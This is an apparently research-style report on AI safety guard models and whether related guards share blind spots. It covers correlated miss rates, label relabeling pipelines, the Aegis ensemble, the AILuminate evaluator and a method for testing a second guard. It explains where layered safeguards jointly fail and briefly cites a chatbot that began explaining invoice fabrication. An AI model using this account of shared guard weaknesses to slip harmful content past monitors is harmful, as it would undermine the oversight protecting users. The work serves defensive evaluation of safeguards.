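Using the conversation labels for replies worked badly, so the jury was useful. The version trained on WildGuard's verdicts scored close to WildGuard on both tests. The version trained on the jury's labels matched it on one test and scored lower on the other. These results fit the idea that training on a guard's labels passes on more of its behavior than using the guard to choose a jury, but average scores can't show whether the models make the same mistakes.

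The jury could also distort comparisons between guards. Ghosh and colleagues took their test set from the same dataset, so the jury's labels count as the correct answers. WildGuard has an F1 of 0.835 on these replies, compared with 0.657 for Llama Guard 3, and some of that lead could come from the jury's tendency to agree with WildGuard. However, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports an almost equally large lead for WildGuard, 0.844 to 0.679, on BeaverTails, which was labeled by people. The gap is therefore weak evidence of bias, but the Aegis 2.0 replies still aren't a proper gold set for WildGuard.

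### How Qwen3Guard's training data was relabeled

To train its guard model, Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's Qwen team used models trained on one part of the data to correct the labels in another. The data contained more than 1.19 million prompts and replies, some written by people and others by language models. Several general-purpose Qwen models voted on the labels for unlabeled items, and their votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small set that people had labeled.

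The team then divided the data into two halves, A and B. On half A, it trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and both models labeled half B. Each item got the models' shared verdict if they agreed and a third label, "controversial", if they didn't. The team then swapped the halves to label half A. It later split the data again and used models trained on each half to correct the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

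Splitting the data prevents a model from repeating wrong labels it has memorized, because a random error in half B can't influence a model trained only on half A. But a systematic error occurs in both halves, so a model can learn it from one and apply it to the other.

As a simplified example, suppose the strict model trains on every unsafe example twice and the loose model trains on every safe example twice. For a recognizable kind of prompt, an ideal strict model answers "unsafe" if more than one third of the original labels are "unsafe", while an ideal loose model does so only if more than two thirds are.

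| Original labels that are "unsafe" | Strict model | Loose model | New label for all such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | safe | safe | safe |
| 50% | unsafe | safe | controversial |
| 90% | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

If all of these prompts are harmful, relabeling corrects the 10% of labels in the bottom row that were wrong. In the top row, it replaces the few correct labels with wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 90% to 100%. The third label helps in the middle row, because users of the finished guard can choose whether to treat controversial content as safe or unsafe. A two-way label would have hidden the disagreement.

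Apart from the human labels, all the verdicts in this process came from Qwen models. If these models consistently misjudge a kind of request, passing labels back and forth between halves won't reveal it. The labels seem good on average. The largest Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 90.0% on seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 85.8% for WildGuard, although Qwen3Guard's average uses whichever treatment of controversial content scores better on each benchmark.

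*DT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard whose developers screened existing labels with a single outside model, GLM-5.1. They started with 1.9 million samples and kept those on which GLM-5.1 agreed with the existing label. When it disagreed, they had it judge the sample three more times. The screening kept 58.46% of the samples. Repeated judgments reduce random errors, but if GLM-5.1 misjudges a kind of prompt every time, the screening is most likely to remove the correct labels for that kind.

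The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as feedback for training an assistant, and it reports that the assistant became much safer without becoming less helpful overall. This training could create shared blind spots more easily than filtering does, because the assistant keeps producing new replies and is rewarded for any harmful ones the guard misses, while a filter can only miss harmful replies already in the data.

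## Whether related guards miss the same content

Related guards probably miss more of the same content than unrelated ones do, but nobody seems to have tested this by running a guard, its descendant and an unrelated guard on the same harmful items. The closest published counts cover Llama Guard 3 and a version fine-tuned from it, but no unrelated guard. In studies of other language models, closely related models often shared more mistakes than other pairs did, but some models from different companies shared just as many.

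### Calculating joint misses

Suppose one guard misses a share p₁ of harmful items and another misses a share p₂. If their misses are independent, both miss p₁p₂ of the items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the general case:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. It is positive if the guards tend to miss the same items, and 1 only if they miss exactly the same ones. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, the covariance of the two guards' scores is the joint-miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the product of their standard deviations is the square root in the formula.

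The table shows the result for two guards that each miss 25% of harmful items. The two middle values of φ come from a study of language models used as judges, described below.

| φ | Harmful items both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 75% |
| 0.24 | 10.8% | 57% |
| 0.37 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% |

A correlated second guard can still be useful. At φ = 0.37, it catches almost half of what the first misses, but it also adds its own false alarms.

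The formula applies only if both guards judge the same text. It fails if the first guard alters a prompt before passing it on, or if an attacker writes a different prompt for each guard. Values of φ are also hard to compare between pairs of guards, because φ can reach 1 only if both guards in a pair have the same miss rate. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, reports that Llama Guard 3 misses 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2%. Even if ShieldGemma missed everything Llama Guard 3 misses, φ would be only 0.72.

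It is hard to estimate φ from miss totals alone. When Liu and colleagues ran the first three Llama Guards on the same benchmarks, Llama Guard 2 missed 62.7% of the harmful ToxicChat prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed 50.0%. The two could have jointly missed anywhere from 12.7% to 50% of the prompts, so φ could be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.77. Totals are more informative when one guard misses very little. On HarmBench prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 49.8% and Llama Guard 3 missed only 2.1%, so they jointly missed at most 2.1%. Llama Guard 3's training data included the first guard's, but it evidently didn't repeat most of the first guard's misses on HarmBench.

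### The nearest evidence from guard models

Alotaibi and Ahmed write that nobody had measured this kind of overlap for any pair of safeguards, but other researchers have published enough data to calculate it for a few pairs. In the most relevant case, Lin and colleagues' work on Reflect-Guard, Llama Guard 3 and a version of it fine-tuned on labels alone shared 107 misses among 754 harmful prompts. That gives a φ between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on which of the paper's two totals for Llama Guard 3 is used.

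This is close to the highest possible φ, which would have been between 0.52 and 0.58 if the parent had also missed everything its descendant missed. Running the parent alongside its descendant would therefore catch almost nothing extra, though for the reasons given earlier, the overlap need not come from ancestry.

Other comparisons within the Llama Guard line provide weaker evidence. The 444 joint misses calculated earlier for Llama Guard 3 and its Qwen student are an estimate that assumes the two guards' misses are independent, not an observed count. Fan and colleagues' totals for Llama Guard 3 and 4 are compatible with almost any overlap in their misses. Wen and colleagues write that the Aegis guard's behavior "closely resembles LLaMA Guard's" because of how NVIDIA built it, but they base this on the irrelevant text described earlier rather than on which content the guards miss.

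Unrelated safeguards also often miss the same content. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3 with Latent Guard, a monitor that reads the protected chatbot's internal activity. Three chatbots answered 366, 411 and 568 persuasively phrased harmful requests, respectively, that both safeguards let through. In one, the user claimed to need the information for fraud prevention, and Gemma 3 12B began explaining how people fabricate invoices. Calculating φ would also require the total number of such requests and the number each safeguard missed. Even without φ, these counts show that a large number of joint misses doesn't prove two guards are related.

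*LongGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared 15 guards on long inputs and grouped them by how they fail as the text gets longer. WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which have no known link, both collapse entirely. Llama Guard 4 is in a group with a version of Qwen3Guard, while two NVIDIA guards are in different groups. Guards in the same group may still miss different items, so the grouping is evidence only about general weaknesses.

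### Error correlations in other kinds of models

Researchers have measured shared errors more carefully in models other than guards. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two chatbot replies is better. They trained two judges from Qwen 2.5 7B with the same method but different random seeds. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, depending on prompt style, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

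If guards behaved like these judges, two related guards that each miss 25% of harmful items would both miss about 13.2% of them, compared with about 10.8% for two unrelated guards, a difference of only 2.4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the correlations cover every wrong choice between two replies, and guards make a different kind of decision. The two judges are also siblings rather than parent and child, so their closest counterparts among guards are NVIDIA's Defensive and Permissive models.

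The same study suggests that sharing weights doesn't always make judges' errors more correlated. Its main group of judges was five models, each used with two styles of prompt. On the RewardBench dataset, the errors of the same model under two prompts had an average correlation of 0.14, lower than the 0.21 between different models. On the UltraFeedback dataset, sharing a model raised the correlation by 0.19. Some judges preferred whichever reply came first and others whichever came second, and for some models the preference changed with the prompt. Instructions can therefore matter as much as weights, which is relevant to Aegis because NVIDIA gave its guards a much longer policy than Meta's.

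Using models from different companies did not reliably prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. The judges were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one judge was wrong, another was 7.7 times as likely to be wrong as it was overall.

Some of this kind of overlap comes from items that are hard for every model. On SafeRLHF, the most safety-related dataset in the study, the average correlation among the ten original judges fell from 0.27 to 0.11 after the researchers adjusted for item difficulty.

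There is clearer evidence that models in the same family make similar errors among models that answer questions about images. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 of these models on 20,001 questions. The average correlation between two models' accuracy on individual questions was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. When Bugaud grouped the models by their errors alone, the groups partly matched the families. On 2.5% of the questions, the most accurate model was right and the majority was wrong, which Bugaud attributes to related models outvoting it.

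The largest family, Qwen2.5-VL, includes three fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and two larger models. It accounts for 10 of the 15 pairs within families, so the average of 0.67 mostly describes one family. Its members may also resemble each other because they share training data. The study supports the general expectation that related models share errors, but it can't separate the effect of inherited weights from that of shared training data.

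A fact-checking study found no benefit from mixing families. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 claims with fixed evidence. They measured overlap with a score called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

"Agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong, and the expected value assumes independent errors. The score was 0.78 between a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model of similar size, but 0.52 between the larger Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model. The two large models both tended to avoid giving a verdict, and they gave the same wrong answer on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

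Pavlíček and colleagues also used Gemma to check findings proposed by the larger Qwen model. Among claims that Qwen had misjudged on its own, 32 of the 59 decided verdicts were wrong when Gemma was the checker, compared with 24 of 52 when Qwen checked its own findings. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support using a model from another family as a safeguard. A high threshold for flagging requests would be a guard's equivalent of a tendency to leave claims undecided. Two unrelated guards with high thresholds could miss many of the same borderline requests.

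Agreement on labels is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than correlated errors are, because two judges also agree when both are right. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five judges sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for working malicious code and requests for security knowledge. Judges from the same vendor didn't consistently agree with each other more than judges from different vendors did. The paper treats this as a sign that using several vendors protected against correlated errors, but measuring how many errors the judges share would require correct labels.

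### Aegis's ensemble of guards

The first Aegis paper proposes running several guards as "experts" and learning from feedback which one to trust. Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted a diverse set, but two of their three experts, Defensive and Permissive, are adapters on Llama Guard. The third is NeMo43B-Defensive.

Each guard starts with a weight of 1, and the system handles items one at a time:

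1. All three guards classify the item.
2. The system picks one guard at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its verdict.
3. A reviewer provides the correct verdict.
4. The system multiplies each guard's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss measures how wrong that guard was.

NVIDIA's test used a learning rate η of 0.05. If a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and both Llama Guard descendants are wrong on the first item, their weights each fall to 0.951. The chance of picking NeMo43B-Defensive next then rises from 33.3% to 34.5%.

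The method has a no-regret guarantee. Regret is the number of mistakes the system is expected to make beyond those of the single best guard, chosen with hindsight. With a loss of 0 or 1 and a suitable learning rate, regret for T items and K guards is at most √(T ln K / 2), so the average regret per item approaches zero as T grows. For three guards and 10,000 items, the bound is about 74 mistakes. If the best guard makes 1,000 mistakes, the system should make no more than about 1,074 on average.

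This guarantee holds for any sequence of items and any relationship between the guards, even if they are three identical copies, so it offers no protection where all the guards fail. If 600 of the best guard's 1,000 mistakes are harmful items that the other two also miss, the system misses all 600 whichever guard it picks. The reviewer's corrections on those items don't help, because they shrink all three weights by the same factor and leave the chances of picking each guard unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the guards could also learn from feedback added to their inputs, but their algorithm changes only the weights.

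Aegis uses only one verdict per item, so even fully independent guards would not give it the benefit people usually expect from an ensemble. The next table compares three ways to use three guards that each miss 25% of harmful items. Two of the guards are related, and the third misses items independently of them.

| φ between the two relatives | Misses if one flag is enough to block | Misses if two flags are needed | Misses if the system picks one guard at random |
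|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 15.6% | 25% |
| 0.37 | 3.3% | 19.1% | 25% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 25% | 25% |

If two of three guards are identical, a majority vote is no better than using one of them alone, because the two copies always outvote the third. Blocking content when any guard flags it keeps most of the benefit of using several guards but produces the most false alarms. Aegis was designed to find a good guard for changing conditions, but it does not combine the guards' coverage.

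The feedback can also miss harmful content. Ghosh and colleagues intended it to come mainly from a company's compliance staff, though in their test on OpenAI Moderation prompts it came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 wrongly considers a kind of harmful prompt safe, guards that flag such prompts lose weight, while guards that miss them keep theirs. To save effort, the paper proposes short periods with feedback followed by much longer ones in which only the best guard runs. During the longer periods, the other guards can't catch what it misses.

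### The evaluator behind AILuminate

Ensembles of guards also grade chatbots. AILuminate, the public safety standard on which Cruz Filho and colleagues based their categories, is also a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association for AI testing. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts from 12 hazard categories, and a group of models decides which replies break its rules. MLCommons used several models because a single evaluator might favor chatbots from its own developer.

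*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons considered the guards Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis-Guard and ShieldGemma for its version 1.0 evaluator, along with general-purpose models, including Llama and Mistral models. MLCommons keeps the evaluator's final members, their training data and the rule for combining their verdicts secret, because a developer could otherwise use the same evaluator to filter a chatbot's replies and get a perfect score.

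The published description is not enough to determine whether Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard are both in the final evaluator. If they are, the evaluator contains a parent model and its descendant. MLCommons fine-tuned some of the evaluator's models for the benchmark. This could have made related models less alike by overwriting inherited errors, or made all the fine-tuned models more alike by teaching them the same labels.

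Two companies had human raters label replies from several AI systems to practice prompts, with three raters for each reply and a majority vote. MLCommons used these labels for fine-tuning and also checks a small percentage of the evaluator's verdicts against human ratings. It tuned the evaluator to call as few harmful replies safe as possible, accepting many false alarms in exchange. Evaluator error was still the largest source of uncertainty observed in the scores, according to the paper.

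Comparing the guards' combined verdict with human ratings is the right way to check for shared errors, because a miss they share counts as an error whether or not they are related. But human raters can miss unsafe content too. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to label unacceptable replies that an average annotator might miss. If ordinary raters label such replies safe, a guard fine-tuned on their labels can learn the mistake, and a check by similar raters won't reveal it.

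A blind spot in the evaluator would affect some grades more than others. Most AILuminate grades depend on the ratio of a chatbot's share of harmful replies to a reference system's. If both systems produce harmful replies that the evaluator misses, the error partly cancels out, but not for the top grade, which has a fixed limit of at most 0.1% of replies breaking the rules.

A cluster of judges with correlated errors can decide a majority vote. Hossain and colleagues looked at 319 RewardBench pairs that the majority of their ten judges got wrong. For 104 of them, removing one such cluster made the majority right. They found these cases by removing each cluster in turn and checking the new majority against the correct answers, so the result shows that clusters cause errors but doesn't show that the errors could be fixed without labels.

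### Tests judged by an ancestor

A test without a gold set can hide inherited errors. Suppose an ancestor, its descendant and an unrelated guard each label the same 1,000 harmful items and each miss 200. The descendant shares 160 of its misses with the ancestor. The unrelated guard shares 40, the number expected if its misses are independent of the ancestor's.

| | Descendant | Unrelated guard |
|---|---|---|
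| Harmful items caught, out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| True recall | 80% | 80% |
| Caught among the 800 the ancestor labels harmful | 760 | 640 |
| Recall according to the ancestor's labels | 95% | 80% |
| Correct flags that count as false alarms | 40 | 160 |

The two guards catch harmful items equally well, but the descendant appears much better because the test penalizes the unrelated guard for catching 160 harmful items that the ancestor missed.

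Using an ancestor to select test items has a similar effect. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) collected 1,442 malicious queries for *SG-Bench*, a safety benchmark for chatbots. They ran the queries from two of their sources through LlamaGuard-7B, the first Llama Guard, and discarded those it classified as safe. This was reasonable, because some of the queries were harmless and Llama Guard agreed with human annotators on 93.92% of a sample of 300. But the filter also removed any harmful queries from those sources that Llama Guard missed. Its recall on the 672 queries that passed the filter is therefore 100% by construction, and a close descendant would probably also do very well on them.

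*SG-Bench* also used LlamaGuard-7B to judge the chatbots' replies, and Mou and colleagues compared this guard with three other judges. The table shows the share of replies to jailbreak prompts that each judge labeled harmful.

| Chatbot | LlamaGuard-7B | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.5% | 13.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| ChatGPT | 14.9% | 16.2% | 38.7% | 29.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 30.3% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 45.1% |
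| ChatGLM3 6B | 34.8% | 36.4% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 37.9% | 49.1% | 53.1% | 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 64.9% | 70.5% |

LlamaGuard-7B found the fewest harmful replies for every chatbot. Its results are closest to GPT-4's, although the paper names ChatGPT as the closest. All four judges rank the six chatbots in the same order, so LlamaGuard-7B was good enough to show which chatbot is safer. This agreement is less reassuring for a comparison of guards. A judge that passes too many replies makes all the chatbots look safer, but it gives an advantage only to guards that pass the same replies.

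GPT-4 flagged 17.4 percentage points more of Mistral 7B's replies than Llama Guard did, so at least that share of the replies was harmful according to GPT-4 and safe according to Llama Guard. In a test that used Llama Guard's labels, a descendant that learned to catch these replies would be marked as raising extra false alarms, while one that inherited its parent's verdicts would get a perfect score on them. The comparison includes no human labels for the replies, so it can't establish which judge was right, and Claude 3 and ChatGPT may simply have applied stricter standards.

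## Finding and correcting inherited errors

A deployer can usually find out which weights a guard model started from, but rarely whose verdicts were used to label or filter its training data. Developers who distrust old labels can have other models check them before training. Three recent projects did this in different ways, but none of their methods can reliably catch a mistake that all of its checking models make. To test whether a second guard catches what the first one misses, a deployer needs a collection of the first guard's misses, which are so rare in ordinary traffic that random sampling finds hardly any.

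### Tracing a guard's ancestors

The developers' paper is the best place to start, because it may describe the labels and filters as well as the weights. Even papers can be unclear, as Meta's is about the teacher of its phone-sized guard. Model cards, the short documents published with a model, usually contain less. In its card for Llama Guard 3, Meta explains that one language model wrote prompts for the training data on code-interpreter attacks and that a model without safety tuning wrote the replies, but doesn't name either model.

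Many developers publish their guards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A model's page there can have a base-model field, where the uploader names the model it was built from. People fill in the page's fields by hand, so an entry may be missing or wrong. The license field for Llama Guard 2, for example, contained only "other" until a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, replaced it in *Change license from other to llama3*. Even a correct base-model entry identifies only where the weights came from. For HarmAug, it would name DeBERTa but not the teacher, Llama Guard 3.

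### What a name beginning with "Llama" reveals

Meta's licenses seem to offer another clue. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who distributes a model trained or improved using Llama models "or any outputs or results" to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. The Llama 3.1 license and Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* have the same rule. Meta released Llama Guard 3 8B under the Llama 3.1 license, and the guard's verdicts presumably count as outputs.

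Earlier licenses were stricter about outputs. Meta banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. The Llama 3 license, which applies to Llama Guard 2, had a naming rule that covered use of the model but didn't mention its outputs. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta then dropped the ban and extended the naming rule to outputs in the Llama 3.1 license.

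A guard model's name that begins with "Llama" shows that a Llama model was used to make it, but not how. NVIDIA built Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the name doesn't show who labeled its data. A guard with unrelated weights that was trained only on Llama Guard 3's verdicts would also need a name beginning with "Llama".

A name without "Llama" is even weaker evidence of a guard's ancestry. HarmAug-Guard's name doesn't begin with "Llama", even though its teacher was a Llama Guard model. Its developers may have read the rule differently or had permission. Someone who deletes training data that Llama Guard flags is arguably using its outputs to improve a model, but the license doesn't mention this case. The license binds people who use the "Llama Materials", which it defines as the models, software and documentation, so a developer who downloads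 a dataset that someone else labeled with Llama Guard may never have agreed to it. The rule also can't reveal descent from WildGuard or any other guard outside Meta's line.

### Three ways to correct labels before training

Developers who can't trace the old labels, or who know the labels are bad, can correct them. Cruz Filho and colleagues overrode their teacher model's labels only in the two places where they had seen it fail, while the three projects described here checked all their labels.

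*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, which proposed routing inputs to specialist guards, introduced GuardZoo, a dataset of 32,460 items from nine older collections. The largest share, 9,219 items, comes from Aegis 2.0, where the jury matched to WildGuard had labeled some of the replies. The researchers relabeled everything with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, working independently, and accepted a label only if all three models gave the same verdict and harm categories. This happened for 20,133 items, and trained annotators from a data company decided the other 12,327. People therefore labeled only 38% of GuardZoo, although the paper calls it human-annotated, and the paper describes no human check of the labels the models agreed on.

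*DT-Guard* had GLM-5.1 judge an item three more times if the model disagreed with the existing label. When GLM-5.1 proposed the same change every time, experts reviewed the change. They kept the item with its new label if they agreed and removed it if they didn't. When the three runs were split, the item got the label "Borderline". The paper doesn't report how many items the experts reviewed. This stage removed nearly 797,000 of the 1.9 million items, and experts are unlikely to have rejected that many changes by hand, so there was probably another filter as well.

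Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, relied on a single teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, when building a guard for toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to override a system's instructions. They had found that many of the public labels came from keyword matching, so they had Gemini write out its reasoning and propose a label for each item. Its labels differed from the existing ones for 20.9% of text items and 20.3% of images. Avinash and colleagues reviewed samples of the changes, but they don't report how many they checked or how often Gemini was wrong.

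The table shows what each procedure does with different kinds of error.

| Situation | GuardZoo | DT-Guard | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old label is wrong and the checking models are right | Corrected | Corrected once an expert confirms it | Corrected |
| The old label is right and one checking model is consistently wrong | People decide | An expert rejects the change, and the item is lost | The wrong label replaces the right one, unless a spot check finds it |
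| The checking models disagree, or one model wavers | People decide | "Borderline" | No second opinion |
| The old label and all checking models are wrong in the same way | The error stays | The error stays | The error stays, unless a spot check finds it |

GuardZoo's procedure seems the best of the three, mainly because one model's blind spot is not enough to get a wrong label accepted. DT-Guard's experts protect the data from bad changes, but they never see items where GLM-5.1 agrees with the old label.

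### Why agreement can hide errors

Suppose three models label 10,000 items as safe or unsafe, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all three would be wrong on 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the items. They would then agree on 7,300 items, and 10 of those labels would be wrong.

Now suppose that each model is still wrong on 10% of the items, but half of each model's errors are on the same 500 items, perhaps requests phrased as innocent questions about demographics. The rest of the errors are independent.

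| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which all three agree | 7,300 | 8,579 |
| Wrong labels among them | 10 | 501 |
| Error rate among accepted labels | 0.1% | 5.8% |

The models agree more often in the second case, but the labels they agree on are over 40 times as likely to be wrong. So a high rate of agreement is not evidence that the labels are good. Using models from three companies helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and the errors of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges described earlier were fairly strongly correlated.

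A fairly small human check would detect errors that the models share. If people labeled 300 randomly chosen items on which the models agreed and found no errors, the error rate among such items would very probably be below 1%. GuardZoo's annotators had already judged 12,327 disputed items, so labeling 300 more would add little work.

### One teacher's errors in place of another's

Relabeling with a single new teacher corrects the old errors that the teacher doesn't share, but adds the teacher's own. In Protect's text data, Gemini changed 9,738 labels from violation to acceptable and only 341 the other way. If the published totals reflect the new labels, those 9,738 were about a third of the texts originally labeled as violations. Many of the original labels were probably false alarms from keyword matching. But if Gemini is too lenient about some kind of sexist remark, it also replaced correct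 labels with wrong ones, and the new guard would learn to miss such remarks.

Avinash and colleagues write that they kept every image label that marked a violation, but they also report that 2,104 of those labels changed to acceptable. The count may include changes that Gemini proposed but they didn't adopt.

The test labels probably come from Gemini too, because the 48,218 texts it checked are the training and test texts combined. On toxic text, the new guard has an F1 of 0.827, compared with 0.687 for WildGuard and 0.376 for Llama Guard 4. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of this comparison because it was the teacher. Their guard has an advantage over the others for the same reason, as does any guard tested on labels from the model that taught it.

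GuardZoo's results suggest that fine-tuning on even carefully corrected labels has limited benefit on other datasets. GuardZoo fine-tuned several guards on part of the data and tested them on the rest, as well as on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which it had left out of the training data. The table gives F1 for unsafe items.

| Guard | GuardZoo, before fine-tuning | GuardZoo, after | Left-out datasets, after |
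|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9% | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 91.3% | 36.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.6% | 90.9% | 65.6% |

After fine-tuning, the three guards are within one point of each other on familiar kinds of data but almost 30 points apart on the left-out datasets. Accuracy on the left-out datasets varies much less, from 81.5% to 84.8%, so fine-tuning may mainly have made Qwen3Guard flag less often. Still, a developer who tested only on GuardZoo would have concluded that the choice of starting guard no longer mattered.

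### Checking labels against a written policy

Another approach is to check whether a label follows from the rules. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up relevant passages of a safety policy and has two copies of a language model argue over a chatbot's reply, one attacking it and one defending it. A third copy scores the reply for policy violations and for practical danger, each from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

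When the system disagreed with a dataset's label, Suleymanov and colleagues sometimes concluded that the dataset was wrong. They print two examples labeled "safe" in JailJudge, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots. In one, a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. In the other, a user asks for a fake news article that would cause panic, and the chatbot offers to help.

They seem to be right about the diabetes reply, because the MLCommons rules in their appendix count medical advice without a clear disclaimer as a violation. The fake news reply is more debatable, because the excerpt contains a promise to help but no article. JailJudge's annotators may also have followed a different policy, in which case neither label would be a mistake.

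Suleymanov and colleagues support these two corrections by citing the policy and don't report an independent check of them. Three annotators labeled a separate set of attacks with good agreement (a kappa of 0.786), but this shows only that people can apply the policy consistently. A legal expert reviewed the system's verdicts and reasoning on 33 privacy and copyright cases and agreed with 93.9% of them. The expert saw the system's argument first, which may have made agreement more likely.

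It is also unclear how many labels in JailJudge are wrong. One version of the system disagreed with about 34 of the 300 labels, and some of those disagreements are surely the system's own errors. An audit like this can help choose which labels people should recheck, but it misses wrong labels that the system agrees with.

### A test for a second guard

A deployer who is thinking of adding a second guard can measure directly how much it would help:

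1. Collect content that the first guard passed.
2. Have people label it under the deployer's own policy, without seeing either guard's verdict.
3. Run the second guard on the items that people labeled harmful. These are the first guard's misses.
4. Calculate the share of these misses that the second guard flags.
5. Run the second guard on the harmless items as well, to see how many false alarms it would add.

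If the second guard catches 80% of the harmful content that the first guard catches, but only 40% of what the first guard misses, the two have overlapping weaknesses. Finding out whether the second inherited them from the first would require testing an unrelated guard, with similar overall recall and false-positive rate, on the same misses.

Each guard's total number of misses can sometimes give a partial answer without this test. Suleymanov and colleagues ran several guards on 1,785 benchmark items, 817 of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 249 of the harmful items and WildGuard missed 96, so WildGuard must have caught at least 153 (61%) of Llama Guard 3's misses. WildGuard may have had an advantage, since some of the items come from its own dataset. Llama Guard 4 missed 235, so it could have caught anywhere from 14 to all 249 of Llama Guard 3's misses.

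### How many items people have to label

Misses are easy to find in a benchmark. Llama Guard 3 passed 986 of those 1,785 items, and a quarter of the passed items were harmful, so labeling about 400 of them would reveal about 100 misses.

Most real traffic is harmless. Suppose 0.5% of prompts are harmful, the guard misses 30.5% of them, as Llama Guard 3 did in the benchmark, and it flags 5% of harmless prompts. The table shows the results for 100,000 prompts.

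| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 500 | 99,500 |
| Flagged | 348 | 4,975 |
| Passed | 152 | 94,525 |

Only about one in 620 passed prompts is a miss. If people label a random sample of 1,000 passed prompts, they will find one or two misses on average, and about one time in five they will find none. Finding 100 misses takes about 62,000 labels, or more than 500 hours of work at 30 seconds each.

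If the second guard catches 50 of the first guard's 100 misses, its true catch rate could still be between about 40% and 60%. The judge correlations discussed earlier suggested that an unrelated guard might catch 57% of the first guard's misses and a related one 47%. A deployer would need roughly 390 misses, which means about 240,000 labels, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The practical solution is to search where misses are likely, such as among prompts that users have complained about, role-play prompts, and prompts on subjects where the first guard is known to be weak. Suppose such a search selects 3,000 of the passed prompts, including 120 of the 152 misses. People would then find 100 misses by labeling 2,500 prompts instead of 62,000.

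The other 32 misses are scattered among more than 91,000 prompts, and the search gives no information about them. If the second guard catches 60% of the misses in the selected group, it catches between 47% and 68% of all 152, depending on how many of the other 32 it catches. Labeling 3,000 random prompts from the remainder would find only about one more miss, so the deployer has to accept some uncertainty or search in other ways.

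The second guard should not be used to choose which prompts people label. If people label only the prompts it flags, it will appear to catch everything the first guard missed, as with the filtered queries in *SG-Bench*. Choosing prompts that scored just below the first guard's threshold is also risky, because a descendant of that guard with a shifted threshold, like the Aegis guards, would catch most of them.

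Human labeling errors distort the results more when misses are rare. If people wrongly label 1% of harmless prompts as harmful, the 62,000 random labels will include about 620 false misses and only 100 real ones. Most of the 620 would count as joint misses, so the guards would seem to share far more misses than they do. Among the 2,500 selected prompts, the same error rate produces only 24 false misses. A second person could recheck every prompt the first labeled harmful by reviewing just 124.
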